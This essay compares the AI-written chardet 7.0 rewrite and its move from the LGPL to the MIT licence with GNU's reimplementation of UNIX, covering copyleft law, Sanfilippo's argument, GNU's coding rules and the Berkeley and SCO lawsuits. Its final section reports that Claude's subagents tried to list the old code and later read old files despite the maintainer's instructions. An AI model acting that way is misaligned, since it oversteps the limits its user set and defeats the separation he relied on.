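# AI rewrites of copyleft code and the GNU precedent: chardet 7.0 compared with GNU's reimplementation of UNIX tools

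## The comparison and the terms it uses

chardet is a Python library that guesses which character encoding a piece of text uses, so that other programs can read the text correctly. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), and Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. On 2 March 2026 Blanchard published version 7.0.0. His release note, in chardet's *Changelog* (2026), described a ground-up rewrite with the same package name and the same public interface. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had written the code in five days from Blanchard's specifications, and Blanchard put the result under the MIT licence, which asks far less of people who reuse the code. Two days later Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to do this. Blanchard replied that version 7.0 is an independent work and that the LGPL does not apply to it. Willison (2026), in *Can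 coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, quotes both of them at length.

GNU's programmers had done something comparable with UNIX, AT&T's operating system. In September 1983, Richard Stallman promised in *Initial Announcement* (1983) to write a complete Unix-compatible system and give it away to everyone who could use it. He planned a kernel, the core program that manages the hardware, along with an editor, shell, C compiler, linker and assembler. Work began in January 1984. Over the following years, GNU's programmers wrote their own versions of the UNIX userspace, the commands, shell, compiler and libraries that run on top of the kernel. Most GNU software now carries the GNU General Public License (GPL), which is stricter than the related licence that chardet dropped.

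People who defend AI rewrites cite GNU as the precedent. Critics answer that GNU replaced closed software with free software, while chardet 7.0 dropped a licence condition that had kept its code free. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes chardet 7.0 as the first high-profile case in which the engineering needed for this kind of licence change was in place, however the courts eventually rule. The dispute matters beyond chardet because the same workflow would work for any project whose source code is public.

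### What the licences require

Copyright covers a program as soon as somebody writes it. The GNU Project's *Categories of Free and Nonfree Software* traces this rule to the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty that most countries have signed. With some exceptions, other people need the owner's permission to copy, change or distribute the program. A licence is that permission, together with any conditions the owner attaches.

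Copyright covers a program's protected expression, which means its code and original structure, but not its ideas or behaviour. A programmer can therefore watch a file-sorting tool at work and write another that sorts files the same way without anyone's permission. If the programmer edits the tool's code instead, the result is a derivative work, a work that incorporates protected expression from an earlier one, and distributing it requires permission.

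Suppose a company sells a proprietary email archive, meaning that customers can run the program but don't get its source code or the right to study, change or share it. The program includes a library that detects character encodings, and the company's engineers have improved that library to recognise an encoding common among their customers. What the company owes, and to whom, depends on the library's licence.

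If the library came under the MIT licence, the company only has to keep the copyright notice and the permission notice in copies of the code. The licence text, reproduced in SPDX's *MIT License* (an entry in a public catalogue of software licences), otherwise lets the company use, modify, sublicense and sell the code. It can paste the notices into an "About" page and keep its improvement secret. Such licences are called permissive because they allow almost any reuse, including in closed products. Blanchard later moved chardet from MIT to 0BSD, a permissive licence that doesn't require even the notices.

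Version 2.1 of the LGPL requires more of the same company. Under the terms in SPDX's *GNU Lesser General Public License v2.1 only*, it must license its modified library under the LGPL to everyone, free of charge, mark the files it changed, and supply the library's complete source code. The rest of the product may stay closed, but the company must tell customers that the product contains the library, let them modify the product for their own use, and allow the reverse engineering they need to debug those modifications. It must also give them a practical way to run the product with a changed version of the library. A customer could then fix a bug in the improved detector and keep using the archive with the fix. A competitor who obtained a copy could also build on the improvement.

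The ordinary GPL is stricter and would let the company combine the library with its product only if the whole product were free. Both licences are copyleft, which means that anyone who distributes the program, or a modified version of it, must pass on the same freedoms. The LGPL applies that condition to the library but lets proprietary programs use it as a separate component. Neither licence requires a company to publish changes it uses only in-house.

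The example also shows that less changed for chardet's users in March 2026 than some of the argument suggests. A company could already put chardet inside a closed product before version 7.0, so many businesses that never modify the library's code will notice little difference. The main change is that anyone who modifies version 7.0 can sell the result without providing the source.

Relicensing means releasing a project under a different licence. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026) describes the common understanding that moving copyleft code to a permissive licence requires either the agreement of the copyright holders or new code that does not derive from the old. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) reports that Blanchard lamented in 2021 that there was no real way to relicense the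 library, and that the LGPL had kept it out of Python's standard library. If the existing code could not be relicensed, the remaining option was to write new code.

A reimplementation is a new program written to behave like an existing one without copying its code. The LGPL covers only the library itself and derivative works of it, so it does not apply to a reimplementation. But the licence counts a straightforward translation into another language as a modification, so a program can share almost no lines with the original and still fall under the LGPL. Pilgrim and Blanchard disagree about whether chardet 7.0 is a reimplementation or a modified copy. Version 6.0.0 remains under the LGPL, and anyone may continue to use and improve it on those terms.

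### Sanfilippo's argument

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the database Redis, blogs as antirez. In March 2026, soon after the chardet release, he published an essay titled *GNU and the AI reimplementations*. He does not number his steps, but the argument comes to this:

1. GNU's programmers acted lawfully and rightly when they rewrote the UNIX userspace.
2. An AI rewrite, properly done, does what they did: it reproduces a program's behaviour without copying its protected expression.
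3. Nothing else about AI rewrites makes a relevant difference. The programmer's or the model's prior exposure to the original does not, and neither do the tool, the speed or the new licence.

Therefore AI rewrites are lawful and fair.

Sanfilippo expects his readers to accept premise 1, and most of them probably do. He adds that Stallman told GNU's programmers to work from specifications and the observed behaviour of the tools, and to make each new tool recognisably different from the old one. He concedes that many of those programmers had probably seen UNIX source code. This concession helps his argument, because if none of them had seen it, the precedent would do little to support a maintainer who had worked on the old chardet for a decade. However, he presents it as a guess and doesn't name any programmer who had seen the code.

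Sanfilippo also cites Linux as a precedent. Linus Torvalds, who wrote the Linux kernel, knew the source code of Minix well. Minix was Andrew Tanenbaum's reimplementation of UNIX, and its licence was restrictive at the time. Tanenbaum attacked the design of Linux in a famous exchange but did not accuse Torvalds of copying. Sanfilippo infers that Tanenbaum thought rewrites were fair, but the evidence is weak because the two men were arguing about how to build a kernel.

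For premise 2, Sanfilippo describes two ways to rewrite a program with a coding agent. The programmer can have the agent turn the original into a specification and then, in a fresh session, write a new program from that specification. Or the programmer can give the agent the original source and tell it to write something as different as possible, using the source both as a description of the task and as an example of what to avoid. In either case, an agent can then search the result for copied passages and replace them. Sanfilippo rejects the idea that a model merely unpacks a stored copy of its training data. He writes that agents make mistakes, change the design halfway and add features bit by bit while the programmer steers. This is an experienced programmer's testimony, and he gives no measurements to support it.

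Premise 2, and therefore Sanfilippo's conclusion, covers only reimplementations that are "properly done". He excludes code that somebody has pasted in, translated mechanically or altered only cosmetically, and he expects courts to look for these practices. Whether chardet 7.0 was properly done is a question of fact that no general argument about AI rewrites can settle.

Most of the disagreement is over premise 3. On exposure, Sanfilippo discusses the clean room, in which one team describes a program and a second team, which has never seen the original code, writes the new one. He calls it "just an optimization in case of litigation", meaning that it makes a lawsuit easier to win, but that a programmer who has read the original and taken only ideas from it has done nothing wrong. He admits that AI has made rewriting enormously faster and cheaper, but denies that this changes the nature of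 the act. He has the least to offer on the new licence. He writes that a lawful reimplementation need not follow the original's licence, and that rules should apply whether or not one likes the ends they serve. That principle is sound for a judge, but ends may still matter when people ask whether somebody behaved well.

Sanfilippo opens the essay by accusing his opponents of inconsistency. He writes that many of the people who now protest against AI rewrites were already programming in the 1990s and cheered for GNU, though he names none of them. Even if he is right about them, the accusation is separate from his argument. Someone who approved of GNU and condemns AI rewrites, but can point to no relevant difference between them, is mistaken about at least one of them. That mistake could be about GNU, so inconsistent critics could still be right about AI rewrites. If they can point to a relevant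 difference, they were never inconsistent, and the dispute returns to premise 3. The accusation also doesn't apply to a programmer born in 2005, who still needs an answer to the three premises.

Sanfilippo never mentions chardet, but others have connected his essay to it. Blanchard, in *chardet rewrite controversy*, cites him by his pen name for the point that GNU reimplemented UNIX with contributors who had seen the code they were replacing, and also borrows his remark about clean rooms. The programmer Hong Minhee, in *Is legal the same as legitimate*, reads the essay as a defence of the chardet release and replies that the GNU analogy counts against it. Sanfilippo's own examples of what AI makes possible mostly differ from the chardet case. They include small groups competing with big companies' systems, and Linux drivers that an agent derives from a manufacturer's closed code. The driver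 example, like GNU, starts from proprietary software, whereas chardet was already free software.

### Lawful and fair

The conclusion contains two claims, that the rewrite is lawful and that it is fair, and people in the dispute have accepted one without the other. Lawful means that the rewrite infringes nobody's copyright and breaches no licence, while fair means that the people who wrote and used the earlier program have no good complaint about how the rewriter treated them. Pilgrim objects on legal grounds, and called the new licence an explicit violation of the LGPL. Hong accepts most of Sanfilippo's legal analysis but objects to the conduct. In a comment that Willison reproduces, Richard Fontana, who helped to write version 3 of the LGPL, said he saw no basis at present for concluding that chardet 7.0 must carry the LGPL. He added that he probably would not have chosen the MIT licence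 himself, even for a rewrite from scratch without AI.

Hong accuses Sanfilippo of presenting a legal conclusion as a moral one. The accusation has some merit, but Sanfilippo does give separate reasons for thinking that reimplementation is fair. He argues that software advanced quickly because the law left ideas free to copy, that the rules are the same for everyone, and that easy rewriting now gives small groups a power that only large corporations used to have. He also thinks a good citizen should add something new when rewriting another person's program, though he would call even a lazy rewrite fair. These reasons support a general freedom to reimplement, but they are less helpful in deciding what a maintainer owes to people who contributed to a project on the understanding that it was copyleft.

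Premise 1 also combines a legal claim with a moral one. GNU could have been lawful because its programmers copied no protected expression, and right for some further reason, such as its purpose. The GNU Project cites purpose to explain why it used UNIX. The Free Software Foundation, the organisation behind GNU, installs a proprietary program on its computers only temporarily, to write a free replacement for that program, and the project felt this justified installing UNIX in the 1980s. The rule concerns using UNIX, not rewriting it. Still, a critic who thinks GNU's purpose made the rewriting right can accept premise 1 and reject the claim that chardet 7.0 was fair.

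Premise 1 is a historical claim that can be checked against the record of how GNU replaced the UNIX tools. Premise 2 depends on how Blanchard and Claude wrote version 7.0, and on how copyright law distinguishes copying code from reproducing behaviour. Premise 3 combines several claims that need separate tests. Prior exposure to the original code mainly affects whether a rewrite is lawful, while the change of licence mainly affects whether it is fair, because a program that copies nothing protected is lawful under any licence its author picks. Rewrites that once took years can now take days, which raises the question of whether a freedom that did little harm when few people could use it will stay harmless when almost anyone can.

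The two projects also differ in naming, which none of the premises covers. Blanchard kept the name chardet, so his rewrite reached existing users as an ordinary upgrade. GNU's name distinguishes it from Unix; it stands for "GNU's Not Unix", according to the GNU Project's *Overview of the GNU System*. Sanfilippo does not discuss replacing a project under its own name, so his argument could hold for AI rewrites in general without covering this one.

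## How GNU replaced the UNIX tools

Sanfilippo's first premise is that GNU's programmers acted lawfully and rightly. This is easier to check than most claims about software from the 1980s because Stallman announced the project publicly, published progress reports and wrote down rules for contributors. Nearly all of this record comes from Stallman and his colleagues, who were campaigners as well as programmers. It is good evidence of what they planned and produced, but less reliable about how their opponents behaved.

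### Why Stallman chose UNIX

In the 1970s Stallman worked at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, where programmers routinely shared code. The sharing ended in the early 1980s, when a spin-off company hired away nearly all of them and the lab's administrators picked a proprietary operating system for the next computer. In *The GNU Project*, Stallman recalls that the owners of every modern system required a nondisclosure agreement even for an executable copy, which a machine can run but a person can't easily read. He thought signing meant promising not to help one's neighbour, and he decided to write an operating system that anyone could share.

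Universities and companies could buy a licence to read AT&T's UNIX source code, but they had to keep it confidential. The licence for Version 7, which AT&T released in 1979, also barred universities from using the code in teaching. Stallman (1985) complained in *The GNU Manifesto* that most businesses could not afford the sources. A good number of academics and engineers therefore knew the code, even though it was secret from the public, and they were also the people most likely to volunteer for GNU.

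Stallman did not think UNIX was the best system available, but the manifesto calls it "not too bad", and he believed he could fill its gaps. Stallman (1986), in *RMS lecture at KTH (Sweden), 1986*, told a student society in Stockholm that he had first considered a free version of MIT's Lisp machine system, but it depended on special hardware. He chose a more conventional system instead, and made it compatible with UNIX so that people could switch easily. The first issue of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU's Bulletin* (1986) adds that UNIX was clean, portable and still gaining users, who would bring their skills and application programs with them. MS-DOS had more users but suited only tiny machines.

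Compatibility also solved the problem of coordinating volunteers, who usually produce pieces that don't fit together when they work part-time and far apart. UNIX contains hundreds of small utilities, each with its own documentation, and compatibility had already fixed how most of them must interact. In his 1983 announcement, Stallman asked each volunteer for "a compatible duplicate of some Unix utility". If the duplicate worked in place of the original on a UNIX machine, it would probably work with the rest of GNU. GNU's programmers mostly worked on UNIX computers and replaced the system's components one at a time. They never hid that they were copying what UNIX did.

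In the manifesto, Stallman also set copyleft terms for GNU and ruled out proprietary modifications. The X Window System, which draws windows on a screen, soon became an example of what he wanted to avoid. MIT released it under a permissive licence, and computer companies added it to their proprietary UNIX systems without the source code, so most of its users had a closed version of a free program.

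### What GNU wrote and what it adopted

When the manifesto appeared in March 1985, GNU had a compiler, an editor, a linker, a replacement for yacc (a UNIX tool that helps programmers write compilers) and around 35 utilities. By February 1986, according to the Free Software Foundation, volunteers had finished `ls`, which lists files, and `make`, which rebuilds a program after its source changes, and others were writing `diff`, `tar` and `find`. The foundation's *GNU's Bulletin* (1987) reports that the linker and `grep`, which searches text, were also in regular use. By 1990 the system lacked only one major part, the kernel.

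The C compiler took two attempts. Stallman began with the source code of Pastel, a compiler from Lawrence Livermore Lab that somebody had told him was free, and added a front end that could read C. But Pastel held a whole program in memory while it worked, and the UNIX machine he was using allowed only 64 kilobytes of stack, a kind of working memory. He started again in 1986. In the Stockholm lecture, he said the new compiler took some ideas from Pastel and others from the Portable Optimizer, a University of Arizona program. The Portable Optimizer wrote each machine instruction as a small algebraic expression so that it could combine several simple instructions into one complex one, but storing those expressions as text made it very slow. Stallman considered modifying it, then wrote his own version around a different data structure. The new compiler, now known as GCC, contains no Pastel code,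 although he reused his own C front end.

GCC is a documented case of a programmer studying other people's code, taking ideas from it and writing something new. Sanfilippo can only guess that this happened elsewhere. The GCC case doesn't show whether anyone did the same with UNIX code, because neither Pastel nor the Arizona program was AT&T's.

Work on the shell, the program that reads a user's typed commands, went less well. In 1985, the manifesto described a shell as nearly complete. Stallman, Goldstein and Tiemann (1988) reported in *GNU's Bulletin, vol. 1 no. 4, February, 1988* that the GNU shell had been "just about done" for a year and a half and that its author had never delivered it. Brian Fox, a Free Software Foundation employee, started over with an imitation of the Bourne shell, a standard UNIX shell. His version became Bash, the "Bourne Again SHell".

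Stallman wanted GNU to be a free system, so he used existing free programs wherever he could find them instead of rewriting everything. He adopted TeX for formatting text, later X for windows, and a version of `tar`, which bundles files into an archive, that had been posted on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. For the kernel, he first planned to adapt TRIX, a research system from MIT, and then turned to Mach, from Carnegie Mellon University. GNU's own kernel, the Hurd, never became fit for everyday use. Linux served as the kernel instead after Torvalds made it free software in 1992.

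In 1988, Stallman and colleagues reported that the University of California, Berkeley, which maintained its own version of UNIX, had decided to release the parts that contained no AT&T code, and that GNU hoped to use some of them. Berkeley in turn was considering using GNU's `make`, `awk` and shell, because it disliked the licence terms for AT&T's latest version. So by then GNU's replacements were useful even to people who already had a licence for the originals.

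The work took much longer than Stallman expected. In July 1986 he told Betz and Edwards (1986), in *GNU'S NOT UNIX*, an interview for the magazine *BYTE*, that he had predicted about two years and had already spent two and a half. He blamed the failed compiler and the time he had put into the editor. The Foundation had one full-time paid employee in February 1986 and three employees two years later. Stallman, who took no salary from it, estimated in late 1986 that he had done more than half of the work so far. Demand for the finished tools also caused delays, because GNU's programmers spent time supporting them on many kinds of computer instead of writing the missing pieces.

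### The rule on proprietary source code

The GNU Project's *GNU coding standards* (last updated 10 February 1989) opens with the rule "Don't in any circumstances refer to Unix source code". The rule covers all work a contributor does for GNU and also applies to every other proprietary program.

Stallman then says that contributors who vaguely remember how a UNIX program works inside may still write an imitation of it. But they should try to organise theirs differently, because the details they remember will then probably be irrelevant and the two programs will not look alike.

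Most of the rule consists of suggestions for making a GNU program different from its UNIX counterpart. UNIX tools were written for small computers and generally economised on memory. A GNU programmer could go for speed instead, by reading a whole file into memory at once, using a more recent algorithm, doing without temporary files or making one pass over the data where UNIX made two. Where modern machines were fast enough, the programmer could choose the simplest method that worked. Another option was to make the tool more general, by removing limits on the size of the input, accepting any character in it, or building in a small programming language so that users could extend the tool. These choices suited GNU anyway, because Stallman had decided not to support 16-bit machines and told contributors not to worry about memory until a program needed more than a megabyte.

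One example in the rule is the GNU assembler, which does in one pass what the UNIX assembler did in two. An assembler turns written instructions into the numeric codes that a processor runs. Suppose line 10 of a program is an instruction to jump to the label "finish", which is on line 50. When the assembler reaches line 10, it hasn't yet worked out the address of "finish". A two-pass assembler reads the program once to work out the address of every label, then reads it again to produce the codes. It needs little memory because it never has to hold the whole program. A one-pass assembler leaves a blank at line 10, records that the address of "finish" belongs there, and fills it in after reaching line 50. It has to keep the unfinished output in memory.

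Both assemblers can produce identical codes from the same program, so a user might not notice the change. But the one-pass version works in a different order and needs a list of unfilled blanks that the two-pass version does not need. A programmer who half-remembered the UNIX assembler could not apply much of that memory to the new one. Dean Elsner, an Australian volunteer, wrote GNU's version. By January 1987 it ran well on VAX computers but was proving hard to adapt to others.

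Line length is a simpler example. The 1989 standards say that most UNIX utilities silently cut off long lines, and forbid GNU utilities to do so. A program that allows, say, 500 characters per line can use a plain array and C's standard text functions. To handle a line of any length, it must request more memory as the line grows. To handle null characters as well, it must record the length separately, because C's text functions treat a null as the end of the text. These two changes affect every part of the program that handles lines. The output for short lines of ordinary text stays the same, but very long lines are no longer cut off.

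The wording of the rule hardly changed over the following decades. In *GNU Coding Standards*, Stallman (1992) tells programmers to organise their imitation "internally" along different lines. The word "internally", missing from the 1989 copy, makes the intention clearer, since the outside of the program was supposed to match UNIX. Stallman (1994) keeps the rule in the version last updated on 28 March of that year, and the GNU Project's *GNU Coding Standards* (2016) still begins the rule with the same ban, in a chapter on avoiding legal difficulties.

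The dates leave a gap at the beginning, because by February 1989 GNU's programmers had been at work for five years, and `ls`, `grep` and the compiler already existed. They were already following the design advice, at least. In 1986 Stallman told Betz and Edwards that practically everything in GNU would handle lines and files of any size, and that a volunteer was about to remove fixed limits from the program that prepares C code for the compiler. Stallman described the ban itself later, writing in *SCO, GNU and Linux* in 2003 that GNU had told contributors not even to look at UNIX source code while developing code for GNU. He did not say when GNU gave that instruction.

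Stallman explained in the same article that he wanted the ban for legal reasons. Copying UNIX source code would not have been ethically wrong, he wrote, but it was illegal, and GNU could not give people a lawful freedom to share if its programmers broke the law. His reason matters for the word "rightly" in Sanfilippo's first premise, because Sanfilippo treats the line between copying code and copying behaviour as fair as well as legal. Stallman respected that line but thought it morally arbitrary. In his view, GNU was right because it gave people software they could share and change, and it would have been no less right if Congress had let him copy AT&T's code.

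### Sanfilippo's account of GNU

Sanfilippo says that Stallman's design advice served both to improve the tools and to give GNU a defence against accusations of copying. Both purposes are documented. He is slightly wrong to say that the tools were meant to improve the Hurd, since the Hurd is only the kernel and most of the tools came first.

There is less evidence for his claim that Stallman told programmers to work from specifications and observed behaviour. The programmers very likely did work this way, since they had UNIX machines and each utility came with documentation. However, the coding standards don't prescribe this method. They cover what a programmer should not read and how to design the replacement, but not how to study the original.

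Sanfilippo's argument depends most on his guess that many GNU programmers had seen UNIX source code or had access to it. The indirect evidence for this is decent. Stallman wrote a rule for people who vaguely remembered UNIX's internals, which he would have had little reason to do if he expected no such people to join. Source licences were also common in universities, where GNU found many of its supporters. But this evidence doesn't show which programmers had seen the source or which tools they worked on. Jay Fenlason, one of the Foundation's first employees, described himself in the newsletter as a UNIX hacker since high school, though plenty of people knew UNIX thoroughly as users without reading its source.

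Fifteen years later, Eben Moglen, the Foundation's general counsel, gave its official position in *FSF Statement on SCO v. IBM* (2003). He wrote that contributors promise not to consult or use the source code of nonfree programs, UNIX in particular, and that the Foundation knew of nobody who had wilfully broken the promise. A contributor could keep that promise and still have read UNIX source at a previous job. GNU therefore never ran a clean room, which would have barred such a person from writing the replacement. It accepted people who remembered the code from years before, but told them not to consult it and to design something different. This precedent is directly relevant to a maintainer who knows the original well.

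The guess is probably right, but it isn't enough to support Sanfilippo's argument. It makes GNU a precedent for programmers who had once seen the original and remembered it vaguely, but not for programmers who consulted the original while they worked, which the rule forbade.

### Gosling's code in GNU Emacs

GNU's best-known early program, GNU Emacs, began with somebody else's source code. Stallman had developed the original Emacs editor at MIT in the 1970s. James Gosling later wrote a version for UNIX, at first let people copy it freely, and then sold it to a software company, UniPress. According to Stallman's Stockholm lecture, a friend who had helped with the early development of Gosling's Emacs said he had a message from Gosling permitting him to distribute his own version. The friend gave that version to Stallman in the summer of 1984, and Stallman meant to change only the editing commands.

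Gosling's editor had an extension language called Mocklisp, which lacked lists, arrays and other things Stallman needed, so he replaced it with a real Lisp interpreter. He then wanted the editor's windows, text buffers and other parts to be Lisp objects, so he redesigned their data formats and rewrote the functions that used them. After about six months he had rewritten nearly everything, and only a small fraction of the code he had received was left when he began distributing GNU Emacs in 1985.

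UniPress then challenged the friend's right to distribute the code. The friend couldn't find the message, which was somewhere on his backup tapes, and Gosling denied having given permission. By Stallman's account, the company nearly settled, then backed out and posted a notice that he was not allowed to distribute the program. It didn't threaten to sue, but the notice scared people off. Stallman rewrote the remaining code in about a week and a half.

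This is Stallman's side of a bitter quarrel, and he spent part of the lecture insulting Gosling. But his admissions that reflect badly on GNU are easier to believe. He distributed code relying on a permission that nobody could produce. If Gosling was telling the truth, early copies of GNU Emacs infringed his copyright.

This episode shows that GNU did not always start from scratch. Stallman had Gosling's program in front of him and replaced it piece by piece until none of the original text remained. Nobody went to court over whether the result still owed something to Gosling's structure, but Stallman's redesign of the data formats suggests that it owed much less than a line-by-line rewrite would have. The code wasn't AT&T's, so he broke no rule about UNIX. He responded to the complaint by removing the disputed code, though he could have argued that too little of it was left to matter.

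### Linux and Minix

Sanfilippo's other precedent is Linux, but he starts with the earlier Minix, claiming that Tanenbaum had long exposure to UNIX source code before he wrote it. That is plausible. Tanenbaum taught operating systems, and he wrote Minix because AT&T's licence for Version 7 no longer allowed him to teach from the UNIX source. He built it as a microkernel, with a small core and most services in separate programs, so its internal design was quite unlike that of UNIX, which is in effect what GNU's rule recommends.

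The evidence that Torvalds knew Minix is firmer. He owned Tanenbaum's textbook, which included much of the Minix source code, and he developed the first version of Linux on a machine running Minix. When he announced Linux to other Minix users in August 1991, he said it contained no Minix code. Linux put all its services in one large kernel, a design that Tanenbaum attacked in his exchange with Torvalds in 1992. People could buy Minix cheaply with its source code, but they couldn't redistribute it freely until 2000, as Sanfilippo correctly notes.

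In 2004, after an American think tank suggested that Torvalds had taken Linux from Minix, Tanenbaum publicly rejected the idea and said that Torvalds had written the code himself. This is better evidence of Tanenbaum's view than his silence about copying. He wrote Minix, so he was well placed to recognize its code, and he still disliked Linux's design.

So Linux is the stronger precedent on exposure, because the programmer, the program he had read and its author's view are all known. It is weaker in another respect, because Linux was a new system with a different architecture and name, and Tanenbaum's students could keep using Minix. Linux was also not free software until Torvalds adopted the GPL in 1992, and Stallman calls the first version proprietary.

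### The UNIX lawsuits

No owner of UNIX appears ever to have sued over GNU's code. People sometimes cite two related lawsuits as if they had settled the code's legal status.

In 1992 Unix System Laboratories, the AT&T subsidiary that then owned UNIX, sued Berkeley Software Design (BSDi), which sold a system based on Berkeley's code. It later added the University of California as a defendant. Berkeley's programmers had worked with AT&T's source for years under licence and gradually replaced it with the help of volunteers, who rewrote utilities from published descriptions. Unix System Laboratories claimed that the system still contained AT&T code and trade secrets. In March 1993 a federal judge in New Jersey refused to halt distribution while the case continued. He doubted, among other things, that Unix System Laboratories still had a valid copyright in an early version of UNIX, because AT&T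 had distributed copies without the copyright notice that American law then required.

The parties settled in early 1994. Berkeley removed three files out of about 18,000, changed some others, and added the owner's copyright notice to about 70 that it could continue to distribute. No court gave a final judgment on whether Berkeley had copied anything. The preliminary ruling also offers little guidance on rewriting in general, since a missing notice would have weakened AT&T's copyright even against someone who copied every line. Even if AT&T had won, GNU could have argued that its case was different, because Berkeley's programmers had worked with AT&T's source open in front of them, which GNU's contributors were not supposed to do.

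The second dispute began in March 2003, when the SCO Group, which said it had inherited the rights to UNIX, sued IBM. SCO accused IBM of breaking contracts and putting UNIX secrets into Linux, and soon said publicly that Linux contained copied code. In an open letter, SCO (2003) put the amount at more than a million lines. SCO used "Linux" so loosely that people who relied on GNU worried too. Moglen replied that nobody had sued the Free Software Foundation, and that SCO, when asked, had not identified any infringing work among those the Foundation held the copyright to. By his count, the Foundation held the copyright to about half of GNU's components, including the compiler, the C library and Bash.

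SCO made at least one specific complaint about Linux, in a letter that eWeek published. It said that a Silicon Graphics developer had removed the copyright notices from UNIX code and contributed the code to the kernel, and that Bruce Perens, a prominent open-source advocate, had admitted the code didn't belong there. That would be ordinary copying, which neither Stallman nor Sanfilippo defends as a rewrite. Stallman said of such cases that some plagiarism was bound to occur in a community of more than half a million developers, and that the remedy was to discard the code and replace it.

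The courts never decided whether Linux contained protected expression from UNIX, and nobody asked them to decide this about GNU. In 2010 a jury in a related case found that another company, Novell, owned the UNIX copyrights, and without them SCO could not sue for copyright infringement. The rest of the IBM case concerned contracts and business conduct, and IBM settled it for $14.25 million in 2021, after 18 years of litigation.

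GNU offers about four decades of open practice by people who told the owner of UNIX exactly what they were doing, but it doesn't offer a legal precedent, which is a court decision that later judges follow or at least have to explain away. The Berkeley case showed that AT&T was willing to defend its rights in UNIX, so its inaction against GNU is some evidence that its lawyers saw no good claim. But they may have had other reasons not to sue. A lawsuit over `ls` would have brought AT&T more ridicule than damages, the Free Software Foundation had little money, and the copyright in early UNIX was shaky.

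The legal half of Sanfilippo's first premise therefore rests on the general rule, which Moglen cited in 2003, that copyright doesn't cover what a program does. GNU's programmers relied on that rule and took care to stay well within it. A maintainer defending an AI rewrite in court could cite GNU as evidence of what programmers have long considered normal, but the judge would still want to compare the two programs.

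## How chardet 7.0 was written

The source code of every chardet version is public, so anyone can compare version 7.0 with earlier ones. Weeks after the release, Blanchard also published the transcripts of his sessions with Claude and a log of the times Claude read old chardet code. He wrote the log to defend himself, but it includes several admissions that hurt his case, and readers can check it against the transcripts.

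### From Mozilla's code to version 6

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and an encoding is a rule for turning those numbers into characters. Most encodings use the same bytes for English letters but differ on most other characters. Byte 233 is "é" in Windows-1252, an encoding for western European languages, and "й" in Windows-1251, which is for Cyrillic. Many files have no label for their encoding, and a program that guesses wrong can show "café" as "cafй". chardet guesses the encoding and gives each guess a confidence score.

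Pilgrim wrote version 1.0 by translating Mozilla's detector into Python by hand. The copyright record for the package in Debian, a Linux distribution, lists Netscape, Mozilla, Pilgrim, Ian Cordasco and Blanchard as copyright holders, under the LGPL. Pilgrim's version was therefore also a derivative work, and he could not have moved it to the MIT licence on his own.

Pilgrim deleted his online accounts in 2011. Other programmers maintained the library, and Blanchard took over in 2012 after merging in charade, Cordasco's separate version for Python 3. He then made hundreds of changes across seven major releases. By 2026 chardet had more than 130 million downloads a month.

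The licence bothered Blanchard for most of that time. Willison dates Blanchard's first public discussion of changing it to 2014. In 2015 Guido van Rossum, who created Python, asked him about chardet's dependencies and stability while considering it for the standard library, the set of modules that comes with every Python installation. According to *The Chardet Controversy*, by the open-source lawyer Heather Meeker, the LGPL ruled chardet out because Python's policy requires a permissive licence. Meeker adds that the policy's FAQ names only two acceptable licences, the Academic Free License 2.1 and Apache 2.0. Blanchard has since used neither, though Meeker thinks other permissive licences would probably be acceptable.

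He also had a technical reason for the rewrite. Version 6.0.0, which he released on 22 February 2026, added 38 languages and was much more accurate than 5.2.0. But in his tests it processed only 11 files a second, compared with 55 for 5.2.0. Each new language added more detectors, and every detector had to read every byte. He started the rewrite three days after the release.

### The rewrite

Blanchard typed his requirements on his phone. The new version had to keep the old name and public interface, contain nothing based on GPL or LGPL code, score well on chardet's test files, run fast and need no other libraries. He also banned very large tables in the source code, because recent versions of Python took too long to load them. The old chardet was full of such tables, so the list drew on his knowledge of its faults. He wanted the program to use several processor cores too, but gave that up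 when the overhead cancelled out the gains.

He used a brainstorming add-on for Claude to turn the list into a design document and then a step-by-step plan that began with the tests. Claude started in an empty repository, a project folder that also stores the history of changes. Blanchard told it not to use LGPL or GPL code and not to look at the existing chardet. He approved only git commands in advance; git is the program that records the changes. By the end of the first day, 25 February, Claude had written and committed the whole detection engine. Blanchard reviewed and tested the code and had Claude revise it.

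He used Claude mainly because he maintains chardet in his spare time and expected that rewriting it alone would take months. He also thought people would doubt that any code he wrote himself was independent, since he had worked with the old version for more than a decade. He calls the process an approximation of a clean room. The comparison is loose, because he already knew the old code when he wrote the specification, and Claude's training data included that code.

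### The old files Claude read

Blanchard distinguishes between a model's exposure to code during training and its exposure to code in its context window as it generates text (context exposure). He considers context exposure the greater risk, because a model can reproduce a passage in its context window far more exactly than one from its training data. His log covers only context exposure.

Willison noticed at the time that the plan pointed Claude to one old file, and the log shows others. In his first reply to Pilgrim, Blanchard said he had started with "no access to the old source tree". Some early commentary treated the rewrite as the product of the public interface and the tests alone. The programmer Armin Ronacher, whom Willison quotes, wrote about a future in which people can reimplement code "from test suites alone".

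The first attempts came on the first day, when a subagent (a helper session that Claude starts for part of a task) tried to list every file in Blanchard's own copy of the old chardet. He refused permission, and refused again when it tried to list the folder above. He then moved the new repository to another part of his disk, and the attempts stopped. On the same day, however, he himself directed Claude to three old files.

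| Date | Old file | Who started it | What Claude took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | `charsets.py` | Blanchard | Which encodings belong to which era |
| 25 February | `create_language_model.py` | Blanchard | Character substitutions for preparing training text |
| 25 February | `languages.py` | Blanchard | Which encodings each language uses |
| 26 February | `__init__.py`, versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | Claude, while updating a benchmark for Blanchard | Names, types and defaults of parameters |
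| 27 February | `universaldetector.py` and `__init__.py`, version 6.0.0 | Claude's subagents | A threshold, a table of encoding names, default behaviour and function signatures |

Blanchard's opening summary makes him look better than the log does. In the summary, he mentions three sessions in which subagents read old code despite his instructions. The log shows five sessions in which Claude obtained old code, and in three of them Claude was doing what he had asked.

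Blanchard defends his own choices by pointing out that he wrote the files. Git records him as the author of every change to `charsets.py` and `create_language_model.py`, and of 14 of the 17 changes to `languages.py`. The other three fixed typos and type annotations. An author can license his own code under as many sets of terms as he likes, so if Blanchard wrote these files from scratch, Pilgrim has little to complain about here. Blanchard also told Claude to take only the data from `languages.py`, not the code.

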